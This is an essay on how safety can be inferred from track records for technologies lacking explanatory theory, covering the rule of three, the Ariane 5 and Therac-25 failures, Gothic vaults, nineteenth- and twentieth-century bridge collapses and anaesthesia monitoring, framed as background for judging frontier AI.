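# When technologies without an explanatory theory stayed safe, and whether frontier AI meets the same conditions

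## What a safety record can show when no theory explains the technology

An atheoretical technology is one whose workings or limits of safe use have no accepted theoretical explanation while it is in use. Masons raised vaults for centuries before anyone could calculate the forces inside them, surgeons used ether long before pharmacologists could explain how it acts on the brain, and doctors now prescribe drugs whose makers state on the leaflet that they do not know the mechanism. The companies that build the largest AI models are in a similar position. Without a theory, people have to infer such a technology's future safety mostly from its track record, the counted history of its uses and failures. Relying on track records has sometimes worked well, but it has also led to deaths.

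"Theory" here has to mean something fairly demanding, like the kind of explanation London describes in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, which ties a decision to a model of the causes at work in its domain. An engineer with a causal model of bridges can work out how a longer span will behave before building it, but with only a list of bridges that stood, the engineer could do so only by assuming a good deal.

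The definition covers two kinds of ignorance, and one can occur without the other. Modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, is an example of not knowing why something works. Its leaflet contains the sentence "The mechanism(s) through which modafinil promotes wakefulness is unknown", which Zittrain (2019) cites in *Intellectual Debt* as typical of many drugs. The same leaflet has sections on dosage and precautions. Trials had given doctors some idea of the conditions under which the drug is safe, even though its mechanism was unknown.

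The programmers who wrote the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance software knew exactly how it worked but were wrong about its limits. They had written it for Ariane 4. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) recounts that they left three variables without overflow protection because they thought the values were physically limited or had a large margin. This was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 had greater horizontal acceleration. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, a number conversion failed, the main and back-up computers both crashed, and the autopilot processed their diagnostic output as flight data.

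For safety, a good theory is useful mainly because it shows where it stops applying. Simon, Kunin and colleagues point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that every branch of physics breaks down outside some range of conditions, and that physicists teach those limits along with the science.

### How AI raised the question

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht received a test-of-time award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for an earlier paper. Rahimi compared the field to alchemy in the acceptance speech. According to *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he meant that machine learning relied more and more on tricks that work well in practice but that nobody understands well.

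Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, found this insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he wrote that engineering artifacts have "almost always preceded the theoretical understanding", citing the telescope, which came before optics, the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics, and the airplane, which came before aerodynamics. He argued that theorists take up a complicated phenomenon only once it has practical importance. He also thought the complaint was dangerous. Researchers had already abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because the methods had no mathematical guarantee of convergence, even though they worked.

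Rahimi and Recht answered within days. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), they wrote that they had not meant "alchemy" as a pejorative and did not want the field to slow down. They said they wanted better experiments more than theorems, with controlled experiments of the kind physicists run replacing "trying things until they work". In one of their examples, changing only the order in which a computer adds numbers could lead gradient descent, the standard procedure for training a network, to a drastically different result.

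The two sides were closer than their tone suggests, since both wanted more understanding and neither wanted to wait for it. But LeCun's argument is about invention. His list records whether the device or the theory came first, and leaves out what happened to users in between. For example, steam engines were in use before thermodynamics was developed, and boilers exploded during that time.

Nearly nine years later, the theory is still missing. Simon and colleagues, who cite the same steam engines and airplanes, write that no unified framework explains why neural networks perform as they do, and that practitioners still train them with methods found largely by trial and error. They argue that a theory is now emerging and hope it will give AI safety work firmer foundations. But the work they describe is meant more to predict average behaviour accurately than to bound the worst case. The resulting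 theory may therefore explain why networks learn well but not yet be able to identify the rare input on which one fails.

Zittrain, a legal scholar, uses the term "intellectual debt" for what builds up when we get answers first and explanations later or never. He thinks the debt is often worth taking on, and that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knows how it works. His main example of a late explanation is aspirin, whose discovery he dates to 1897 and explanation to 1995.

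The second date should be 1971, when John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, messenger molecules that trigger inflammation among other things. Vane and Botting (2003) say that little was known before then about how such drugs really act. Other researchers identified the enzyme involved in 1975, according to Proteopedia's *Aspirin effects on COX aka PGHS*, and Vane received a Nobel Prize in 1982. The 1995 date comes from the University of Chicago Chronicle's *How aspirin works*, which reported that a Chicago team had found the precise chemical mechanism. Aspirin splits in two and attaches one part inside a tunnel in the enzyme, which blocks the raw material from passing through. Aspirin's main effect therefore went unexplained for 74 years, not 98.

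The explanation that bears on safety may come later than the first explanation of how a drug works. Vane explained aspirin's benefit twenty years before researchers explained why it harms the stomach. Around 1991, several groups found that the enzyme aspirin disables exists in two forms, one that works in nearly all cells and one that the body makes when needed, as in inflammation. Aspirin also disables the first form in the stomach, which causes excess acid and sometimes ulcers.

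Zittrain has three reasons to worry about AI in particular. First, people who do not know how a system works cannot easily predict what it will do in unusual situations. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that it looked unchanged, and Google's image classifier labelled it guacamole with complete confidence. Second, systems can interact in unexpected ways. In 2011 a biologist found an ordinary used book about flies on sale at Amazon for over $1.7 million. One seller's software set its price at 99.83% of a rival's, while the rival's software set its price at 127.059% of the first seller's, so each round raised both prices by about 27%. Each seller presumably understood their own rule, but nobody had tried the two together. Third, money and prestige may shift from basic science to applied prediction, leaving fewer people to work out the missing explanations.

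### The rule of three

Suppose nothing has gone wrong so far. How much does that show? Let each use of a technology fail with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. A single use goes well with probability 1 − p, and n uses in a row all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. By the usual convention, statisticians discard any value of p that would give the clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives solves

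(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n independent uses show no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 3,000 uses without a failure, the bound is 1 in 1,000 (the exact solution is 1 in 1,002). A technology with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 uses without a failure.

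Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, brought the rule to surgeons' attention when keyhole surgery was booming and some surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon with 100 clean operations can rule out only complication rates above 3%. They recommend the formula for more than 30 operations, because the approximation is less accurate for smaller numbers.

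Under this rule, showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes three million uses without a failure, and reanalyzing the same data cannot reduce that number. A single failure among the 3,000 uses would raise the bound from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. Even with no failures, the record is compatible with a thousand failures in the next million uses, which matters a great deal for a product that spreads quickly.

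Assessors of ordinary software seldom rely on the count alone. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) lists other evidence they can use: formal analyses of the code, the history of similar systems, and improvements in how the developers work. When no theory explains a technology, much of this evidence is thin or missing, so assessors have to rely more on the count.

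### What the count takes for granted

The formula assumes that p is the same for every use, whether already counted or still to come, and that someone notices when a use fails. These assumptions lead to four conditions: a bounded operating envelope, stable units, fast and visible feedback, and a passive object.

The operating envelope is the range of conditions within which people have tried a technology and mean to use it. This condition assumes that future uses will resemble past ones, an assumption that Ariane 5 broke in a single step. The envelope can also shift without anyone deciding to change it, as happened with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. Schäbe and Braband estimate, very roughly, that the machines had given 50,000 treatments without an incident by the day before the first overdose.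 The rule of three would have put the failure rate below 6 in 100,000. The next 50,000 or so treatments brought six overdoses, a rate of about 12 in 100,000. One of the faults had been in the program from the start but took effect only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so the fault became more likely to appear as they grew more skilled.

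The software probably changed during those years too. A safety record is a count of the uses of one unit, such as one aircraft type, one drug or one version of an AI model, on the assumption that the unit stays the same throughout. Schäbe and Braband hold that a component usually has to count as a different component once a bug in it is fixed. Taken literally, that means a company that repairs its product every week never has more than a week's record.

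Discarding all earlier evidence after each change seems too strict, and keeping all of it is plainly too lax. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much to keep when a driverless car goes from winter to summer driving in the same city. Their assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under the most pessimistic starting beliefs compatible with that and a few similar judgements, 1,000 failure-free traffic scenarios in winter count as about 120 in summer. Nearly nine-tenths of the evidence is lost, even though the assessor expects the change to be for the better. The example also keeps the car itself fixed, and the paper leaves software updates to future work.

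The uses counted must also be independent. A thousand copies of one deterministic program given the same input will all succeed or all fail, so they count as one trial. Even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, lead to "seriously misplaced confidence", according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*.

Inferring safety from a clean record assumes feedback, meaning that people can see when a use has gone wrong. If they notice only one failure in ten, the upper limit on the failure rate is ten times higher, so 3,000 uses with no recorded failure support a claim of 1 in 100, not 1 in 1,000. Delay has a similar effect. If a harm takes five years to appear, uses from the last five years provide no evidence about it yet. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore recommends asking two questions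 of any medical study that recorded no harms: how thoroughly did the researchers look, and how many patients did they follow for how long?

Failures can be hard to recognize even when assessors are looking for them. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can overrule a driverless car's planned movement. If the monitor intervenes, the car brakes and nothing happens, that outcome does not show that braking was necessary, so assessors have to reconstruct what the car would otherwise have done. They also find that when a log records failures without distinguishing missed dangers from false alarms, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to read it cautiously. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) raises a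 worse possibility, that the tests may systematically miss the inputs on which the system fails. More clean results from the same tests cannot rule this out, so the assessor needs another kind of evidence.

A passive object does not change its behaviour in response to use or testing. A stone arch, for example, carries its load in the same way whether or not an engineer is measuring it. An adaptive object does change, by evolving, learning or recognising a test. Bacteria exposed to a drug are a familiar example. An adaptive object's failure rate under observation may differ from its failure rate in use. The rate in use matters more, but further testing only makes the estimate of the rate under observation more precise. If use itself causes the change, the old record becomes less informative as the new one accumulates. Schäbe and Braband do not list passivity as a separate requirement, but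 they do require the process that triggers failures to stay the same over time, and an adaptive object can violate that requirement even if nobody modifies it.

### Whether people can afford to learn this way

Reversibility and small individual failures determine how much harm is done in collecting the data, though the arithmetic doesn't require them. The size of an individual failure is the harm that one occurrence does by itself. Since np, the expected number of failures, is about 3 at the bound, a test of 3,000 uses meant to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 should be expected to produce about three failures if that is the true rate. That is acceptable for a new kind of kettle. Three lost airliners would be terrible, and nobody should accept such failures where a single one could harm a whole country. The method assumes that people can survive enough failures to learn the rate.

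Reversibility is how far people can stop using a technology and undo its harm once they know of a fault. Relying on it assumes that they will learn of the fault in time to act. Aviation is a case where they do. An aircraft type might make about 1,000 test flights before certification, by the figures in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), while a successful type may make a hundred million flights or more. A thousand safe flights are far too few to show that a hundred million will be safe, but at first the regulator needs confidence only in a small fleet for perhaps six months. That confidence comes partly from the test flights and partly from evidence about how the developers built and checked the software. Six months of safe service then support confidence in a larger fleet for the next six.

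This works as long as somebody can still refuse the next step and ground the aircraft already flying. Many technologies can no longer be controlled in this way by the time anyone wants to do so. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to change while its effects are unknown but has become hard to change by the time they are known.

Testing whether these six conditions separate safe technologies from harmful ones requires historical cases of both kinds. A selection of technologies that turned out well would not show whether the failures had met the same conditions. The seven historical cases and three AI cases that follow therefore include boilers that burst, medicines whose harm took years to appear and refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, alongside stone vaults, anaesthesia and jet airliners.

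## Stone vaults and iron bridges: safe inside the tried range, dangerous beyond it

People have built arches for about 6,000 years, but builders began to use a scientific theory of the forces inside them only in the nineteenth century. Before that, masons worked by proportion. *Galileo was Wrong* (Huerta, 2006) describes a late Gothic manuscript that derives the dimensions of a whole church from the span of its choir. The wall is a tenth of the span thick, and the buttress, which props the wall from outside, is three tenths of the span deep. A choir 10 m across needs 1 m walls and 3 m buttresses, and one 20 m across needs 2 m walls and 6 m buttresses. Masons considered such rules correct for a building of any size.

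Another rule set the thickness of a buttress using only a drawing. The mason divided the curve of the arch into three parts, drew a line from one of the dividing points to the springing, where the arch meets its support, and extended the line by the same length. The end of the line marked the outer face of the buttress. For a semicircular arch, this makes the buttress a quarter as thick as the span. Huerta shows the construction applied to the cathedral of Gerona and the much smaller Sainte-Chapelle in Paris.

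### Galileo's objection and Huerta's answer

Galileo attacked proportional design in 1638. If a builder doubles every dimension of a structure, its weight grows eightfold, but the cross-section of each part grows only fourfold. Each square centimetre then carries twice the load. This is the square-cube law, and it implies that a large structure is weaker than a small one of the same shape. Galileo applied it to palaces and temples. Many historians of engineering have agreed with him, so they have to explain how masons built the great cathedrals with a wrong rule.

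Huerta accepts the law but denies that it determines whether a cathedral stands. The law concerns when a material breaks, and the stone in a cathedral is far from breaking. The main piers of St Peter's in Rome carry an average of 1.7 newtons per square millimetre, while a medium sandstone crushes at about 20. The Cambridge engineer Jacques Heyman writes in *Why ancient cathedrals stand up* that a column of medium sandstone could rise 2 km before its own weight crushed the base, and a granite one 10 km.

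Masonry arches usually fall because they lose stability. Each stone passes a force to the next, and the curve through the points where this force acts at each joint is called the line of thrust. Robert Hooke worked out its shape in 1675. It is the curve of a hanging chain turned upside down, because a chain can only pull and an arch of loose stones can only push. If the line stays inside the stonework, the stones press together and the arch stands. Where the line reaches the edge, the joint can open like a hinge. An arch with three hinges is still stable, but with four it normally folds up and falls.

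Heyman turned this into a theory in 1966, using three assumptions:

- Masonry never crushes.
- It has no resistance to being pulled apart.
- The stones never slide over one another.

From these he derived the safe theorem. If even one line of thrust can balance the loads while lying wholly within the masonry, the arch will not collapse. The real forces need not follow that line. They shift whenever a foundation settles or mortar decays, and the arch cracks a little but stays standing. This is a large part of why old masonry tolerates movement and decay so well.

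The theorem also explains why the masons could ignore size. If every dimension of an arch doubles, each stone weighs eight times as much. All the forces grow by the same factor, so their directions don't change, and the line of thrust keeps its shape and its relative position in the arch. A line that lay inside the small arch therefore also lies inside the large one.

For a semicircular arch, the thinnest ring that can contain a line of thrust is about 1/18 of the span. In Huerta's example of an arch spanning 18 m, this limit is about 1 m. An engineer who checked only for crushing would add 80 mm and find the stresses acceptable, although the arch would be on the verge of folding up. The usual practice of doubling or tripling the limit gives a ring 2 or 3 m thick, which any mason could see was safe.

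Galileo's law does eventually limit the span of an arch. In Huerta's example, a sandstone arch of twice the limiting thickness reaches its permitted stress at a span of 128 m, and the stone crushes at 640 m. Masons could not have calculated these limits, but they built well below them. The Pantheon in Rome spans 43 m, and an exceptional medieval bridge at Trezzo in Italy spanned 72 m.

Later engineers have found cases where Heyman's simplifying assumptions fail. Boothby and Coronelli's *The Stone Skeleton* (2024), a reappraisal of Heyman's paper of the same name, shows stones that have slid in the arches of Milan Cathedral and describes vaults at Beverley Minster in England that have sagged by more than 10 cm. It attributes the sagging to rotating buttresses and to creep, the slow deformation of masonry under a steady load. Katalin Bagi's *When Heyman's Safe Theorem of Rigid Block Systems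 Fails* points out a fourth, unstated assumption, that the blocks are rigid, and constructs simple piles of blocks that collapse even though a balanced set of forces exists for them.

These objections limit Huerta's argument more than they refute it. Crushing and creep depend on stress, which grows with size, so Galileo's law matters wherever they do. Some masons also departed from strict proportion. The Spanish architect Rodrigo Gil's rules made buttresses relatively more slender as buildings grew, whereas Galileo's law would suggest making them relatively thicker. In *Geometry and equilibrium*, Huerta regards Gil's rules as a finer adjustment for thin vaults and towers.

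Medieval masons knew which shapes stood. As Heyman says, builders found those shapes by trial and error and turned them into rules. The trials were informative because an arch's main load is its own weight, which it has to carry as soon as the builders remove the temporary timber frame beneath it. But a mason who knew only the rule could not tell that it would stop working at some size, or why. Huerta therefore goes too far when he concludes that medieval masons understood masonry more deeply than modern engineers do.

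### Beauvais

On 29 November 1284, vaults in the choir of Beauvais Cathedral in northern France collapsed, twelve years after they were finished. At 48 m, they were the highest of the Middle Ages. The vaults at Amiens, among the next highest, reached 42 m.

Nobody has settled the cause of the 1284 collapse at Beauvais Cathedral. *Beauvais Cathedral* (Rodríguez Elizalde, 2025) lists nine explanations, including poor workmanship, excessive spacing between the piers and the failure of some slender stone shafts near the flying buttresses. Maury Wolfe and Robert Mark tested a scale model in 1976 and blamed cracks caused by changing winds. The cathedral's own history also names a storm as the likely trigger. *The Collapse of the Beauvais Cathedral in 1284* (Mario Como, 2009) investigates whether the piers slowly bent out of line as their mortar crept. Heyman calculated that the choir was basically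 stable and later suggested that the ground had settled.

The ground now looks like the least likely of these causes. *Cathédrale de Beauvais*, by Vernhes, Renault and Zotna, argues that the soil drains too freely to have gone on settling for years. It adds that the medieval repairers made the choir heavier without strengthening its foundations, which they would hardly have done if they had distrusted them. It infers that the upper parts had been too flexible, because the repairs stiffened them. It traces the fault to a decision during construction to raise the vaults by several metres, on supports whose tried proportions suited a lower building.

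If they are right, Beauvais supports Huerta, because the builders left the tried range by changing the shape. A larger church with the old proportions might have stood. Como's explanation would make size itself part of the problem. A pier twice as large in every dimension is no more slender, but it carries twice the stress and so is closer to buckling. Crushing is easier to rule out, because Huerta gives an average stress of 1.3 newtons per square millimetre in the main pillars, less than at St Peter's.

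The rebuilding lasted until about 1340. The builders put new piers between the old ones, turning three bays into six, and according to Rodríguez Elizalde no later cathedral in Europe attempted a greater height. But in 1569 work began at Beauvais on a tower of about 150 m over the crossing, although there was still no nave to brace it on the western side. The tower fell in 1573, after witnesses had recorded it moving slowly and visibly over months and even years.

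### Five bridges and the effects their designers neglected

Iron and steel allowed much longer and lighter structures, but with smaller safety margins. Heyman puts the average stress in the piers under a cathedral tower at less than a tenth of the stone's crushing strength. The iron girders of the Dee Bridge in Chester had a safety factor of only 1.5. Slender metal parts can also buckle, bowing sideways and failing under a load too small to crush them.

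In a 1977 paper, the British engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker examined 143 structural accidents. According to Sean Brady, a forensic engineer who reviews their work, they found a repeated pattern in large bridges. Some effect mattered little in the early examples of a design, so designers did not account for it, but it became decisive as the bridges got larger. The designers had provided the strength that accepted practice required, but the bridges failed through "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour".

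At the Dee in 1847, the effect was sideways buckling combined with twisting. Foundries seldom cast beams longer than about 30 feet, so engineers joined them end to end and added wrought-iron ties as a precaution. Robert Stephenson's bridge extended this arrangement to almost 100 feet. The ties squeezed and bent the girders, though the designers thought they gave reserve strength. According to UNC Charlotte's *Bridge Failure Cases*, workers added 5 inches of ballast to the deck in May, partly to protect against sparks, and the bridge gave way under the next train. Five people died. The government inspector had disliked this form of trussing. Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian at Duke University, reports in American Scientist (2004) that the inspector virtually admitted approving the bridge because so many apparently successful ones already existed.

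The Tay Bridge in Scotland fell in a storm in December 1879, taking a train and 75 passengers with it. Its designer, Thomas Bouch, had neglected the sideways force of the wind, assuming a maximum barely a fifth of what it might have been that night. A later study of photographs of the wreckage also found evidence of metal fatigue, the cracking under repeated loads that destroyed the Comet airliner in the 1950s. The Tay is a poor example of a design stretched too far, since none of its spans was longer than those engineers had already built. The president of the court of inquiry called the bridge badly designed, badly built and badly maintained.

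At Quebec in 1907 the problem was the buckling of large compression members, each made of several steel ribs held together by a lattice. The bridge was a cantilever, with arms reaching out from piers on each side to carry a central span. Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, had lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet, which would have made it the longest cantilever span in the world. The designers did not revise their weight estimate of 62 million pounds until much of the steelwork had been made, and the real weight was about 73 million. Cooper accepted the extra stress, although the permitted stresses were already higher than past practice allowed.

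The engineers had some warning. From June onwards, workers found bends in the members under the greatest compression, and one bend grew from 19 to 57 mm in less than two weeks. The engineers argued about whether the parts had arrived bent, and Cooper suggested that something had hit them. On 29 August he telegraphed the contractor's office to add no more load. The office did not pass the order on, and the bridge fell that afternoon, killing 75 of the 86 workers on it. When investigators later tested one-third-scale models, the rivets in the lattice sheared and the member buckled. The official commission concluded that engineers knew too little about steel columns to design such a bridge economically. They could still have built a safe one, but only with considerably more metal.

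The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge in Washington State, fell in 1940 in a wind of 42 miles an hour. It fell mainly because the wind set its light deck moving in a way that designers did not take into account, rather than because of the wind's steady push. The deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 on the George Washington Bridge in New York, and was more than twice as long relative to its width.

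John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, had studied the suspension bridges that failed and, as NASA (2013) describes, considered wind the greatest danger to them. He used heavy decks, stiffening trusses and extra cables to keep his bridges still. These worked so well that by the 1900s engineers had little reason to think about wind-driven motion. Later designers left out Roebling's diagonal cables as redundant and gradually made decks narrower and more flexible. Several bridges of the 1930s moved noticeably in the wind before the Tacoma bridge fell. Investigators found that the Tacoma design followed accepted practice, so a written code based on that practice would probably have allowed it.

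The last of the five cases involves steel box girders, long hollow beams made from welded plates. Two bridges built with them, at Milford Haven in Wales and West Gate in Melbourne, collapsed during construction in 1970. The plates buckled because of slight errors in their shape and stresses left by welding.

### The thirty-year pattern

The five dates are 1847, 1879, 1907, 1940 and 1970. The gaps between them look regular, at 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. Sibly and Walker raised this pattern for discussion and accepted that it might be coincidence. They suggested as a possible cause that thirty years is about one professional generation, long enough for engineers to forget why a design method worked and where it stopped being valid.

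In 1993 Petroski used the pattern to predict that the cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from straight cables attached to towers, was the type most likely to suffer a major failure around 2000. Its spans were growing quickly and its cables had begun to vibrate unexpectedly. By 2004 no completed bridge of this type had failed catastrophically. Petroski then proposed that two footbridges, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London, might count as the predicted failure instead. Both swayed so much under pedestrians that the authorities closed them, in 1999 and 2000 respectively, but neither fell down. After a road bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he told Discover that 2007 "might still be in the range", but he later excluded that bridge because undersized connecting plates had caused the collapse.

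A forecast this flexible could easily match events by chance. If a bridge failure counts when it happens up to seven years before or after the due date, 15 of every 30 years qualify, so about half of all randomly timed failures would match. Counting a different type of bridge, or a closure instead of a collapse, makes a match even more likely.

The original pattern has a similar weakness, because it rests on five cases chosen from many more accidents. It leaves out the Silver Bridge between West Virginia and Ohio, which fell in 1967 and killed 46 people, because the cause was a small flaw and metal fatigue. That exclusion may be reasonable for someone studying new types of behaviour, but it makes the regularity depend on judgements about which failures count, and some of these are doubtful. Leaving out the Tay because its spans were ordinary would make the first gap 60 years. Five cases chosen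 in this way are not good evidence for a cycle, so Petroski's date for the next failure, around 2030, deserves little weight.

The explanation of the failures is much better supported than the cycle and does not depend on it. At the Dee, Quebec and Tacoma Narrows, engineers extended a successful design until something they had safely ignored became important. Nobody died on the two footbridges, but they show the same process. Designers had allowed for the vertical force of footsteps but not the smaller sideways one. Once these bridges began to sway, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made the swaying worse.

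Accident studies cannot show how often such extensions fail. The Forth Bridge in Scotland, a huge cantilever of a type then relatively unfamiliar, was an immediate success. Engineers first intended cable-stayed bridges for spans of up to about 1,200 feet, but by 2006 designs exceeded 3,000 feet, as Petroski wrote in the magazine of the American Institute of Steel Construction. Going beyond the tried range is often safe, but earlier successes give little idea of which step will be dangerous.

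### Why success did not reveal the limit

Gothic masons had little more than proportions to work with, but their rule covered the way their buildings were most likely to fail. Bridge engineers had far more theory and could calculate forces and test samples of metal, but their calculations left out the way their bridges failed. The Ariane 5 programmers made a similar mistake.

The masons were also lucky in their material. Stone is so strong in compression, and so heavy, that shape determined whether a structure stood at every size they had reason to build. They did not know this, and their record would have looked just as good if the size limit had been 80 m instead of 128 m. An engineer in 1846 looking back on a series of sound iron girders was in much the same position, except that the limit was close. A standing bridge shows that the load was below what it could bear, but not by how much,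 so more bridges of the same size do not help show whether a longer one would be safe.

Measurements can reveal a shrinking safety margin that a count of successes misses. The growing bends at Quebec and the moving bridge decks of the 1930s were signs of this, and they appeared before anyone had an adequate theory of the danger. Engineers took similar signs on cable-stayed bridges more seriously. At the Dong Ting Lake Bridge in China, cables 10 inches thick swung by as much as 4 feet in the wind. Engineers fitted a damper to one cable, saw it stay almost still while its neighbours swayed, and then fitted dampers to the hundreds of others. Petroski thought such repairs had made bridge builders too confident that they could control any new problem. He warned that a serious accident could still happen until engineers fully understood the aerodynamics.

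## General anaesthesia: an unexplained effect watched minute by minute

An anaesthetist can often see a sign of trouble within minutes, while an engineer may wait years for a bridge to show one. General anaesthesia makes a patient unconscious and insensitive to pain during an operation, then wears off. Doctors have used it since the 1840s and now give it to more than 300 million people a year, according to *Windows to Consciousness*, a recent review of the research. They still cannot fully explain how it works.

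Scientists have parts of a theory of how anaesthetics work. They first thought that the drugs acted on fats, then looked for proteins that the drugs bind to, and now concentrate on the brain circuits that the drugs disturb. A full explanation is difficult partly because drugs with very different structures and targets all remove consciousness. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (Kordas, 2026) concludes that anaesthesia usually disrupts coordination in the brain without silencing it. Cells may keep firing and responding to sensations while communication breaks down between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. This describes propofol, a common injected anaesthetic, and the inhaled vapours fairly well. Ketamine instead reorganizes brain activity and may leave the patient with experiences generated from within.

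Kordas also warns that patients who neither respond during an operation nor remember it afterwards may still have been conscious. Anaesthetists therefore cannot fully verify that a patient is unconscious, though they have much better signs of whether the patient is about to die.

### Adjusting the dose by watching the patient

The usual measure of an anaesthetic vapour's strength is the concentration in the lungs that stops a patient from moving in response to a painful stimulus. For halothane, introduced in the 1950s, the pharmacologist S. H. Ngai gives a figure of 0.76% with oxygen, or 0.2% with nitrous oxide added, in the report of the National Halothane Study. Anaesthetists can use this measure without a theory of consciousness because it depends only on whether the patient moves.

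An anaesthetist may start with a stronger mixture to put the patient under quickly and then reduce it. Too much halothane weakens breathing and lowers blood pressure, but the anaesthetist can see both changes early enough to act. After the anaesthetist turns off the vapour, patients usually respond to sounds within 10 to 15 minutes, and about half of the halothane leaves the body in 20 minutes.

These signs help only if someone is watching and knows what to do. In 1848, Hannah Greener became one of the first people to die under chloroform, two minutes after her operation began. Her doctor monitored her with at most a finger on her pulse, and knew little about chloroform or resuscitation (Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation [APSF], 1999). John Snow, a London physician who studied such deaths, described the need to measure pulse and breathing to judge the depth of anaesthesia and detect a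 failing circulation.

Doctors also compared drugs by counting deaths. The *Report of the Collective Investigation Committee on Anæsthesia* (1895) covers 51,846 anaesthetics from one year, mostly in Germany. Chloroform accounted for 17 of the 20 deaths, a rate of about 1 in 1,924 uses. Other drugs and mixtures accounted for three deaths in roughly 19,000 uses, or about 1 in 6,400. Three is a small number, and the patients given chloroform may have differed from the rest, but the count still gave doctors a reason to suspect the drug. Chloroform remained in use until the middle of the twentieth century, according to APSF's *Risk Modification in Anesthesiology*.

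In the first very large count, *A study of the deaths associated with anesthesia and surgery*, Beecher and Todd (1954) reviewed 7,977 deaths among 599,548 surgical patients at ten American university hospitals between 1948 and 1952. They attributed one death per 1,560 patients to anaesthesia, or about 384 in total. They estimated that anaesthesia killed 2.4 times as many people as polio in 1952.

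Beecher and Todd also found that death rates were six times higher when anaesthetists used curare or similar drugs, which paralyse the muscles. *Is lower-dose sugammadex a cost-saving strategy for reversal of deep neuromuscular block?* explains that curare had let surgeons work on relaxed muscles under lighter anaesthesia, which patients tolerated better. But 63% of the deaths were from respiratory failure. Beecher and Todd did not assign patients at random, so some of the excess may reflect the kind of operation for which doctors chose curare. Still, respiratory failure is what one would expect if a drug that paralyses the breathing muscles had not fully worn off. Curare also stops patients from moving, so the anaesthetist can no longer rely on movement as a sign that they are too lightly anaesthetized.

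### Whether monitoring saved lives

In 1978 Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer, and his colleagues published a study of critical incidents in anaesthesia, meaning errors or equipment faults that had harmed a patient or could have. Gaba (2000), in *Anaesthesiology as a model for patient safety in health care*, describes the method as adapted from aviation. Researchers use it to find out what mishaps have in common, not to measure how often they happen. Near misses are useful because they are far more common than deaths and hospitals can learn from them without anyone dying.

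Harvard's rules for monitoring came out of a similar look at past accidents. The university's malpractice insurer had asked whether anaesthetists could prevent the worst ones, and a committee examined old claims and concluded that closer monitoring would help considerably. Its rules became mandatory at nine teaching hospitals in 1985, and Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues published them in *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986). They required:

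- an anaesthetist in the room throughout
- blood pressure and heart rate readings at least every five minutes
- continuous checks on breathing and circulation
- an alarm for a disconnected breathing machine, and an oxygen analyser on every anaesthesia machine

National insurance data showed that even basic monitoring was missing in many accident cases, though many anaesthetists probably thought they already did all this. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted its own standards in 1986. *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020) calls them the first detailed minute-to-minute requirements for daily practice in modern health care.

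It is hard to show that the rules saved lives. *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* reports that Eichhorn found 11 major accidents due solely to anaesthesia in over a million cases at the Harvard hospitals from 1976 to 1988. Eight were preventable failures to ventilate the patient or deliver enough oxygen. Only one accident happened after the rules were introduced, but that period was short. If operations were spread evenly over those years, about three of the 11 accidents would have fallen in it even if the rules had no effect, and the difference between three and one could easily be luck.

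The pulse oximeter, which clips onto a finger and uses light to estimate the oxygen in the blood, spread during the same decade. A multicentre trial randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have one or not, and found no significant reduction in deaths. It was very unlikely to find one, because such deaths are rare. *Risk Modification in Anesthesiology* put deaths directly related to anaesthesia at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 4,000. At those rates, even a perfect device could prevent only one to three deaths among the 10,400 or so patients without an oximeter. The British and Irish anaesthetists' association, AAGBI (2007), accepted that the evidence linking monitoring to fewer deaths was circumstantial. It still recommended monitoring, and said that most people would now consider a trial without it unethical. The recommendation seems right for the oximeter, because a patient who is short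 of oxygen needs help whether or not a trial has enough deaths to show the benefit.

The long-run fall in deaths is much clearer than its cause. *Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries* (Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues, 2012) combined 87 studies covering more than 21.4 million anaesthetics. The table gives its estimates of deaths per million.

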